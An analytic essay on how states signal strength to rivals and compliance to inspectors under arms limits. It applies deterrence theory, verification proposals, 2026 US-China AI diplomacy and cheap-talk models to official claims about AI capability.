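# Looking strong to rivals and compliant to inspectors: mixed signals under arms limits and what they imply for official AI claims

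## Deterrence, arms limitation and official claims about capability

When a treaty limits a country's weapons or technologies, the government's public claims about their strength reach both foreign rivals and treaty inspectors. Suppose a defence minister announces that the country's newest AI system can break into any military network in the world within a day. A rival's generals would ask whether to call off a planned operation. An inspector working under an AI treaty would ask how the country built such a system if it kept to the limits it signed. The minister would like the generals to believe the claim fully and the inspector to believe it less, but both see the same public statement.

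The problem of looking strong to rivals while looking compliant to inspectors is much older than AI. Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Cold War superpowers all faced it over nuclear weapons, missiles or poison gas, and most of the evidence on how governments handle it comes from their conduct. As of December 2026, no agreement limits frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Any conclusion about how governments would talk under one is therefore a forecast, and it depends on an agreement that may never be made.

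### The basic terms

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. In the simplest model, a rival would gain G from attacking and lose L if the defender struck back effectively. The rival holds off when p × L is larger than G, where p is its estimate of the probability of an effective response. Because deterrence depends on this estimate, a defender with weak forces and a fearsome reputation may deter attacks better than one with strong forces that nobody believes in.

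Arms limitation is an agreement between states to cap the number, type or use of a weapon while each keeps some of it. Signatories continue to deter one another with what they hold under the cap. The limited quantity is whatever the agreement counts or caps, such as warheads or kilograms of enriched uranium. It is seldom exactly what rivals fear. A count of warheads is a fair proxy for the damage a country could do, but the proxies for AI are much worse.

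Treaty partners rarely take compliance on trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Some verification needs no help from the state being watched, because governments can use their own satellites, radars and listening posts, which arms controllers call national technical means. The rest is cooperative. A state submits a declaration, which is a formal account of its holdings, and inspectors visit sites to check it against what they find.

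Satellite images can show a new data centre and its power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing, so Harack and colleagues expect unilateral methods to be of limited use in checking rules about computation. Verification for AI therefore relies more on declarations and visits, and so on what states choose to say.

An official claim is a statement about capability made by a government, or by a developer on whose word a government relies. The definition includes developers because private companies train the strongest models and usually know more about them than any ministry does. An official claim can overstate or understate capability. Suppose a system can break into one network in three. A minister who announces a higher rate is overstating its capability, and is also bluffing if he or she knows the true rate. It would be an understatement to tell inspectors that the system is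 no better at intrusion than ordinary commercial software.

A government can also decline to make a claim. If it stays silent, others must rely on what they can observe, which may be a lot. Ambiguity takes more effort, because the government has to keep others unsure whether a capability exists, neither asserting it nor credibly denying it. For example, the US Navy has long refused to confirm or deny that particular ships carry nuclear weapons. Because such statements contain nothing false, an inspector cannot show that a state lied just by showing that it was ambiguous.

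A false claim does not prove that anybody lied. A misstatement is deliberate only if the speaker knows it is wrong. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, but tests miss things, and users sometimes discover an ability months after release. A ministry that repeats a developer's figure in good faith also repeats any mistake in it, and clerks sometimes miscount chips. Leaders sometimes believe subordinates who lie to please them, so the same claim can be a lie at one level of government and an honest mistake at the next. Outsiders tend to learn that a claim is false well before they have evidence of intent, which usually has to come from documents, defectors or the speaker's conduct once the error is known.

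### What an AI agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the specialised chips that run AI, the computation used to train a model, or capability itself. The choice determines how much an official boast about capability reveals about compliance.

Chips are the easiest to count because they are expensive physical objects made by few suppliers. Under a cap on chips alone, an inspector would learn almost nothing from the minister's announcement, since a country can build a very good or a mediocre model with the same hardware.

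The most detailed proposal so far would limit training compute, the total computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that building it with present methods risks human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the limit is below the compute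 used to train models that anyone could already download in 2025.

To enforce the ban, coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Concentrations of chips matter because they can complete large computations much sooner. By a rough estimate, at about 10^15 useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a hidden facility with 1,600, worth perhaps $50 million at the same price, would need about a week.

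However, a cap on compute does not stop capability from growing. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve, so they would restrict some AI research too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap and says outright that it would not pause AI development, even if set below the amount of compute developers commonly use. A boast made under a compute cap is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it might reflect a forbidden training run or a clever method that the treaty allows.

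Other proposals would limit capability directly. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Progress past successive thresholds would require proof of sufficient safeguards, and the proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way of tracking progress. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, thought this a fancy way of setting no limits at all, in a commentary with the same title. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an outright prohibition. Limits of this type would make the minister's position much harder, because claiming very high capability under a treaty that caps it would be close to admitting a violation.

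Limits are only one kind of agreement that states might make about AI. Harack and colleagues group the possible agreements into five families and estimate how far each could be verified, both when they wrote and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
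| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work jointly toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for data-centre computation | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

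The "no" for data-centre rules seems to conflict with the view of Scher and colleagues, who believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group asks states to accept. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which developers can spread training across many sites, algorithms improve fast, and the rules must cover secret military and intelligence computing without exposing the secrets. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks. A state that refuses this access has fewer ways to prove its claims, even when they are true.

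### States A and B

Two imaginary countries will help in comparing the historical cases with AI. States A and B are rivals with the world's two strongest AI industries. They sign a treaty that caps the compute used in every training run. Each declares the location and chip count of its large data centres and admits inspectors to check. Both also continue to watch each other with satellites and spies. The treaty contains no rule on the models' capabilities.

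Suppose A's developers discover a better way to train and, working at the cap, produce a model that would have needed ten times as much compute a year earlier. A's minister truthfully announces the result, and B's generals become more careful. But B's inspectors now find it harder to tell whether A kept to the cap, because a secret run at ten times the cap with the old method would have produced an equally good model. A could clear itself by explaining the new method, but it especially wants to keep that method from B. So A may prefer to say less about the model than it could, even though it has broken no rule.

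If A had cheated, it would have the same strong model and a better reason to keep quiet. If A had neither cheated nor discovered anything, it might still want B's generals to think it had done one or the other. B has to work out which of these is true from A's statement or silence.

B's ability to respond to a breach also matters. Finke makes the pessimistic assumption that signatories could not switch off one another's AI development, and concludes that states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. On that assumption, much of A's benefit from complying comes from being believed.

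B also has to consider what happens after the treaty ends. Finke surveyed arms and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for voiding it entirely. They mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. B would then care about A's latency, meaning how quickly A could build what it does not yet have, as well as the models A already runs.

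### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the real candidates for A and B, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new round of talks on AI safety. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In July, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials valued such talks partly for the insight they give Washington into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American AI in the same way, so even talks about safety give each side a chance to gauge the other's capability.

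Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the United States and China held a first session in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House chose that wording because Trump dislikes the term "AI", but a reader who did not know that might well take it as a claim about what the machines can do.

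CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

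In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also cover ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging test methods might one day make official claims easier to compare, but it would not oblige either country to publish any results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) observed that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep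 humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Because the understanding concerns who takes a decision, a country could honour it fully with AI of any strength.

As of 5 December, no later US-China step on AI is publicly known, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have agreed so far caps chips, training compute or capability. Washington restricts the chips that China can buy, and tightened those rules in November, but it does so unilaterally, and China has accepted no ceiling. Officials still speak freely about capability. In the interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind" and warned of "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks.

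## Why a state gains from looking strong, and why from looking weak

Governments have reasons to play down what their AI models can do, even though no AI treaty yet gives them one. They also have reasons to exaggerate, which would persist under a treaty. Most of the research on both kinds of reasons comes from political scientists who study how wars start and how states handle military secrets.

### Reasons to look strong

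A boast strengthens deterrence if it makes a rival think an effective response more likely or more damaging. The look of military equipment can have the same effect. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on the upper decks, in plain view, while American ships kept missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more dangerous.

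A reputation for strength also helps a state in negotiations. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100, either of which can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives the winner everything. If State B thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 from a war and will refuse any smaller share. If State A convinces B that A is certain to win, B expects to lose $20 by fighting and should settle for almost nothing. A gains from this belief whether or not it is true. But if each state is certain of its own victory, each insists on at least $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both.

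During a crisis, showing a new weapon can partly substitute for moving troops. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024) built a formal model of such crises in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* and concluded that a state might reveal a secret capability in place of direct military pressure, to restrain a rival that likes taking risks, or to offset setbacks in a war elsewhere. A state whose army has just done badly in a small war especially needs such a display, because its rivals will have lowered their estimates of its strength.

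Allies also hear these claims. An ally that doubts its protector may build its own weapons or seek a deal with the other side. Holmes adds that people and societies tend to side with likely winners.

Leaders also want to look strong at home to voters, the armed forces and, in a dictatorship, anyone who might be planning a coup. Private AI developers have a similar motive, because investors and customers pay for capability. But home audiences do not always reward a show of strength. In July 1914 the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany backed Austria against Serbia, partly, according to Fearon, out of worry that Germany's Social Democrats might not support a war that Germany seemed to have started.

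A weak state can gain from boasting just as a strong one can, so rivals discount what either says. Fearon shows this with a simple game in which state A wants to take something from state B but does not know how hard B would fight. B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A took less after a fierce announcement, B would make one whether or not it was willing to fight. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement and takes what it would have taken anyway. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like these, which the speaker loses nothing by making, which bind no one and which nobody can check.

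The same thing happened to true warnings in 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning changed few minds in Berlin. A state can convince its rival only by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would not want to copy, such as mobilising troops or building expensive weapons. Fearon allows an exception for states that often deal with each other in similar situations, since they may build a reputation that gives words alone some credibility.

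### Reasons to look weak

A state that may soon have to fight has a reason to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining convincingly how it planned to win.

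Fearon thought this logic plausible but said that nobody had worked out the theory. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) did so, starting from China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American forces from taking over North Korea, and openly sending a large army might have persuaded them to halt. Instead China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea in secret. In late November the American command still thought it faced no more than about 70,000, and it launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas. A mass Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive.

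In Slantchev's model, a challenger demands a share of something that an opponent also wants. If the opponent refuses, there is a war, and the opponent must decide whether to pay for extra forces before fighting it. The opponent does not know whether the challenger is weak or strong. Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Challenger | Chance of winning if the opponent adds no forces | Chance of winning if the opponent adds forces |
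|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 25% |
| Strong | 70% | 45% |

Suppose the extra forces cost a tenth of what is at stake, so they are worth buying only if they improve the opponent's chances by more than 10 percentage points. They add 25 points against a strong challenger but only 5 against a weak one. If q is the probability that the challenger is strong, the opponent should buy the extra forces when 25q + 5(1 − q) is greater than 10, which means when q is above 25%.

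A large demand is therefore risky for a strong challenger. It reveals the challenger's strength and may win a better deal, but if the opponent refuses, the challenger has lost surprise and fights with a 45% chance of victory instead of 70%. Slantchev shows that a strong challenger will sometimes make the same small demand as a weak one, accepting a worse deal to keep surprise in case of war. So a rival that does nothing threatening may still be strong. Whether China reasoned this way is disputed. The historian Chen Jian argued in 1994 that its leaders wanted a war, in which case they had no use for deterrence and their secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects that reading.

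Some capabilities may stop working once the enemy learns of them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders might have impressed Moscow by revealing this, but they kept it secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

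The Navy was more open about what it intended to do. A threat to attack Soviet missile submarines gives away much less than an explanation of how to find them. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found they had long implied that American forces would hunt these submarines in a war. The head of the Navy then said so outright in January 1986. Perse inferred the Soviet reaction from American statements, so the effect on Moscow is less certain than the pattern in the statements themselves.

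Green and Long argue in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability if it is not unique and if they doubt the adversary could counter it. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The method of interception was useful but ordinary, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to counter it.

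A government can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what a system does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. However, one of the main sources for this account helped design the deception campaign, and the Soviets might have failed to find a countermeasure even without it.

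A display of strength can also speed up an arms race. The opponent in Slantchev's model pays for extra forces only when it thinks the challenger is probably strong enough to justify them, and the same reasoning applies to research budgets. If State A's minister announces a large advance in AI, officials in B who want more money for their own programme have a new argument, so A might have kept its lead longer by saying nothing.

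The most dangerous response is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails if states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of attack then deters a rival from starting a programme that would greatly shift the balance of power. If a rival can hide its programme, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can react. Knowing this, the other state may attack without conclusive evidence.

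A rival has reason to attack, roughly, when q × S > C, where q is the probability that a dangerous programme exists, S is the harm the rival expects if the programme succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking now. If S is ten times C, any q above 10% is enough. Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way. They think the United States did not attack North Korea because a war there would have cost far more and a North Korean bomb would have changed American options less. A state under suspicion therefore benefits from making its weapons programme look weak and its ability to respond to an attack look strong. A denial alone will not lower q by much, since a state with a secret programme would deny it too.

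*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a bomb while another watches and waits to attack until success seems imminent. The watching state has imperfect information, so it is sometimes surprised by a finished bomb and sometimes attacks a programme that was not close to one. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, in the data Bas and Coe used to test the model, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of cases where observers put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9% where they thought it was further off. Attacks were rare in both groups, so the exact ratio means little, but governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought the bomb was near.

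These results give a state a reason to seem further from a bomb than it is. They also help explain Bas and Coe's surprising claim that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. An observer that sees how little progress a programme has made may relax, giving the programme time to succeed.

But a state may also gain from seeming close to a bomb. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when others believe it is nearly finished, and that late deals have to be more generous. A state that expects a late deal will refuse an early one. If other states believe a country is a year away from a bomb, they might therefore attack it or make it a very good offer.

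### Compliance and weakness

A state under an agreement has another reason to appear modest, because it wants inspectors to find it compliant. Compliance differs from weakness, because a state complies by keeping within the agreed limits and is weak if it could do its rivals little harm. A country with a small, ineffective and forbidden weapons programme is in breach despite being weak, and a country can comply even if its permitted forces could destroy its neighbours.

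Complying with arms control can expose a state's weakness. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that states comply more readily when they do not fear that revealing their capabilities would leave them vulnerable in a later war. A government that obstructs inspectors may be hiding a forbidden weapon or how poorly defended it is.

The pressures to look strong and to look compliant conflict only when a claim that frightens a rival also makes a breach seem more likely. How often that happens depends on the agreement.

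If a treaty allows each side 1,000 nuclear warheads, a president who hints at having 1,400 frightens the rival but also admits a breach. The president can instead say that the missiles are accurate, that the submarines carrying them are hard to find and that their crews are ready. These claims don't add to the warhead count, and 1,000 warheads that would reach their targets are enough to frighten a rival. A state has much less room to look strong if the treaty permits no warheads, because claiming to have even one admits a breach. It can still hint at its latency, meaning its ability to build a bomb, if the treaty lets it keep the necessary materials and skills.

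A cap on training compute falls between these cases, since a strong model may come from a breach or from a better method. Suppose B's inspectors think there is a 10% chance that A has cheated, and that a cheating state would have an 80% chance of producing a model as good as the one A has announced, while an honest state would have a 20% chance. The announcement should raise their estimate that A cheated to about 31% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). If better methods spread until an honest state had a 60% chance of producing such a model, the same announcement would raise the estimate to only about 13%. The conflict between looking strong and looking compliant would therefore be worst just after an unexpected advance in training methods, when the country that made it would have the most to boast about.

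The approach Green and Long describe for stealth would not help A much here, because if A hid its method, it would also hide its proof of compliance. A would do better to boast about things the cap doesn't cover. If the treaty limits only training, for example, A could boast about how many copies of the model it can run at once, or how well its armed forces have learned to use the model.

Finally, a treaty might set no ceiling and only require states to report their largest training runs. A high figure would not breach such a treaty, so a state could look as strong as it likes as long as its public claims match its declaration. Bluffing would be riskier, because the state would have to either repeat the false figure to inspectors or explain why its public claims were higher. But a state might still report a falsely low figure because it fears attack, wants to avoid a race or needs to protect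 secrets.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that would need no treaty. They expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that seems to be getting close, they expect, with cyberattacks at first and perhaps missiles later. This threat should deter countries from openly bidding for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

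Nuclear deterrence and MAIM reward opposite kinds of claim. A country that relies on nuclear retaliation is safer if its rival is sure that the country's missiles work, but under MAIM a country is in more danger if its rival is sure that the country's AI project is about to succeed.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as described, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gets this by multiplying the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%), the chance that China then delays the American effort by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney acknowledges that China would be less willing to attack if it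 expected a fierce response. Delaney also points out that if American leaders thought sabotage and retreat very likely, their best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how advanced the other's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often would not know. Satellites and spies can track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might also be too fast for governments to react to, or spread among too many laboratories to follow. A government could then miss a real bid for superintelligence, or bomb a data centre that was only going to run a national cloud service. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent sent to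 measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. The article adds that China might put out false information to make its AI seem less advanced, which would be rational because it could prevent sabotage.

Delaney gives several reasons to think the problem is less serious. American developers probably lack the security to keep Chinese spies from following their work. AI that automates its own research would probably improve over months or years, which leaves time to notice. A sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady, although that argument weakens if progress speeds up. Deterrence also doesn't need an exact threshold. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, but Russia still has to be careful.

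The reply about espionage is stronger for American claims than for Chinese ones. AI Frontiers agrees that security at American laboratories is poor but says Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, even though leading Chinese companies release many models openly. If so, Washington would find it harder to check a modest Chinese claim than Beijing would to check a modest American one, and China would have more to gain from understatement. A state that sees a rival's project clearly may also misjudge what it will lead to. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's type of AI will produce superintelligence, so Beijing could have excellent intelligence and still fail to act.

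Even perfect information might not prevent an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and puts more weight on his other main cause of war, the difficulty of making binding promises. A leading country could prove exactly how advanced its AI was and sincerely promise not to misuse it, but once it had overwhelming power, nobody could hold it to the promise.

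State A would probably stop gaining from looking weak once State B could no longer sabotage its AI project. If A had superintelligence that B could neither disable nor destroy, A would gain from telling B, because B might then give way without a fight. Until then, B would expect A to claim only modest progress, whether A was years from success or nearly finished.

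## One statement heard by two audiences

State A wants to look strong to B's generals and compliant to the inspectors. If it tries to frighten the generals and reassure the inspectors in separate talks, neither audience has much reason to believe it, since A would say the same things whether or not they were true. Both might believe A if it made a single claim in public, because a lie that helped it with the generals would then hurt it with the inspectors.

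*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes when this happens. Its examples come mostly from business and domestic politics. For instance, a company wants bond-rating agencies to think it is very profitable and its trade union to think it is not.

### The model

A speaker knows which of two situations holds. Two listeners do not, but they agree on how likely situation 1 is. Each listener chooses between two actions, one of which is best for that listener in situation 1 and the other in situation 2. Neither listener cares what the other does. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener's action.

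Four numbers describe the speaker's interests. The speaker gets v1 if the first listener responds correctly in situation 1, and v2 if that listener responds correctly in situation 2. For correct responses by the second listener, the speaker gets w1 in situation 1 and w2 in situation 2. The speaker gets zero from a listener who responds incorrectly. A positive number therefore means the speaker wants that listener to know the truth, and a negative number means it would rather the listener were mistaken.

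As in Fearon's game, the speaker can use only cheap talk. In a pooling outcome, the speaker says the same thing in both situations, so the listeners learn nothing. This outcome is always possible, because a speaker whom everyone ignores has no reason to be informative. In a separating outcome, the speaker says different things in the two situations, and the listeners are right to believe what the speaker says.

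The speaker can talk honestly in private with the first listener only if v1 and v2 are both at least zero, and with the second only if w1 and w2 are both at least zero. In public, v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 must both be at least zero, because one lie misleads both listeners and the speaker has to weigh the gain from one against the loss from the other. Five cases follow.

| Case | Honest in private | Honest in public |
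|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both listeners | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | With one listener | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes |
| Subversion | With one listener | No |
| No communication | With neither | No |

A politician who wants the votes of both liberals and conservatives may be an example of mutual discipline. Each group would ignore a private assurance that the politician is on its side, but a public one might be true because it loses the politician votes in the other group. In subversion, the second audience makes a statement less credible. The writer of a reference may be less honest if the candidate is going to read it, and Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summit talks held entirely in public might contain nothing but posturing.

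A speaker who would be honest with each listener alone would also be honest with both together, because if all four numbers are at least zero, their sums must be too.

### State A's payoffs

In situation 1, A is over the treaty's cap on training compute, and in situation 2 it is within the cap. The first listener is B's military, which should hold back from a confrontation in situation 1, because A is then stronger than the treaty allows, and press ahead in situation 2. The second listener is the inspectorate, which should report a breach in situation 1 and clear A in situation 2. Suppose for now that the inspectors work for an international body, so that A can speak to them without B hearing.

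If v1 = 5, v2 = −2, w1 = −3 and w2 = 4, A always wants B to hold back and the inspectors to clear it, but how much it wants each depends on whether it is over the cap. If A is over the cap, B's restraint is worth 5 and clearance is worth 3, perhaps because A has a secret project that a confrontation would endanger. If A is within the cap, B's restraint is worth 2 and clearance is worth 4.

In private, A would tell the generals that it was over the cap and the inspectors that it was within it, whatever the truth. Neither audience would believe it. In public, if both audiences believe what they hear, A's payoffs are:

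| True position | A says it is over the cap | A says it is within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Over the cap | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| Within the cap | 0 | −2 + 4 = 2 |

Under mutual discipline, A does better by telling the truth whether it is over or within the cap, so both audiences can believe it. This requires A to care at least as much about frightening B as about clearance when it is over the cap, and at least as much about clearance as about frightening B when it is within the cap.

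Openly admitting to a breach may be less strange than it seems, because a government that left a treaty and then displayed the forbidden weapon would be doing much the same thing.

Now suppose the penalty for a breach is much heavier, so that w1 is −8. If A is over the cap and says so, it gets 5 − 8 = −3, so it would rather claim to be within the cap. If w1 stays at −3 but A badly fears an invasion, v2 might be −6. If A is then within the cap and says so, it gets −6 + 4 = −2, so it would rather claim a breach it has not committed. A single change in A's circumstances can thus tempt it to understate or overstate its strength, even though it still wants the same two things from the same two audiences.

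Private talk also fails in both of these variants. Subversion requires one audience to which A would tell the truth in private. Suppose the inspectors reward countries that confess to breaches, so that w1 is 1 while w2 is still 4. A would now tell the inspectors the truth in private. If v2 is −2, it would also tell the truth in public, since 5 + 1 and −2 + 4 are both positive. If v2 is −6, it would not. A country within the cap that feared an invasion might therefore tell the inspectors in private that it was compliant but refuse to say so where B could hear.

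Confidential declarations would help in that case only if they stayed confidential. In a treaty between A and B alone, the inspectors might be B's own officials, and then A could not tell them anything without telling B.

### Reasons to say nothing

Even if A could make an honest public claim, it might prefer to stay silent. The effect of silence depends on how each audience acts when it is unsure.

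Suppose B's generals lose 9 if they press ahead when A is over the cap, and 1 if they hold back when A is within it. They should then hold back whenever they think the chance of a breach is above 10%. Suppose the inspectors think a false accusation is as bad as a missed breach, so they report a breach only if they think it more likely than not. If everyone puts the chance of a breach at 30%, the generals hold back and the inspectors clear A. By staying silent, A then gets a payoff of 5 if it is over the cap and 4 if it is within it, compared with 2 in either case for an honest statement.

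Farrell and Gibbons call such situations incoherent, though nobody in them is irrational. The listeners fear different mistakes. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. If the boss tells the truth, one of them will leave for another job, but if the boss says nothing, both may stay in the hope of being promoted. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to make informative statements in public, although the speaker might be willing to make meaningless ones in private.

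Silence can also hurt A with both audiences. Suppose the generals would hold back only if they put the chance that A is over the cap above 50%, and the inspectors would report a breach if they put it above 10%. If silence leaves both at 30%, the generals press ahead and the inspectors report A. A's payoff is then −3 if it is over the cap and −2 if it is within it, so it should speak up. Ambiguity about a breach therefore suits a country with a cautious rival and lenient inspectors.

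If both listeners, when in doubt, would act as though they believed the same thing, silence has no such advantage. A could then make a statement that A would want the audiences to believe only if the statement were true. Farrell and Gibbons think rational listeners should accept such a statement, so they expect honest talk whenever it is possible in these simpler cases.

The reasoning changes if listeners cannot put a probability on what they do not know. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* uses such uncertainty to explain why the United States has long avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan. In the model, China is deterred as if it expected the Americans to fight, while Taiwan maintains its own defences as if it expected them not to. Each seems to prepare for the answer that would be worse for it, and both responses suit Washington. Ambiguity would serve a country under a cap on training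 compute less well. Rival generals preparing for the worst would assume it was strong, but inspectors doing the same would assume it had cheated.

### Many levels of capability

A real government has more to report about its AI than whether it has broken a rule. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) let the truth lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the two listeners responds with a number. The speaker wants both numbers to equal the truth, while each listener prefers a number that is higher or lower than the truth by a fixed amount, called its bias.

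The inspectors, for example, might want to apply more scrutiny than A would like at every level of capability. Their bias is then positive, and A is tempted to understate its capability to them. B's generals might want to be less cautious than A would like, so their bias is negative and A is tempted to overstate its capability to them.

If A cares equally about both responses, speaking in public is like speaking to one listener with the average of the two biases. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and a bias of one half in either direction is too large for A to convey anything in private. But if the inspectors' bias is +1/2 and the generals' is −1/2, the average is zero, and A can publicly state its exact capability and be believed. If the inspectors' bias is zero and the generals' is −1/2, A can tell the inspectors everything in private,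 but the average bias of −1/4 is too large for A to convey anything in public.

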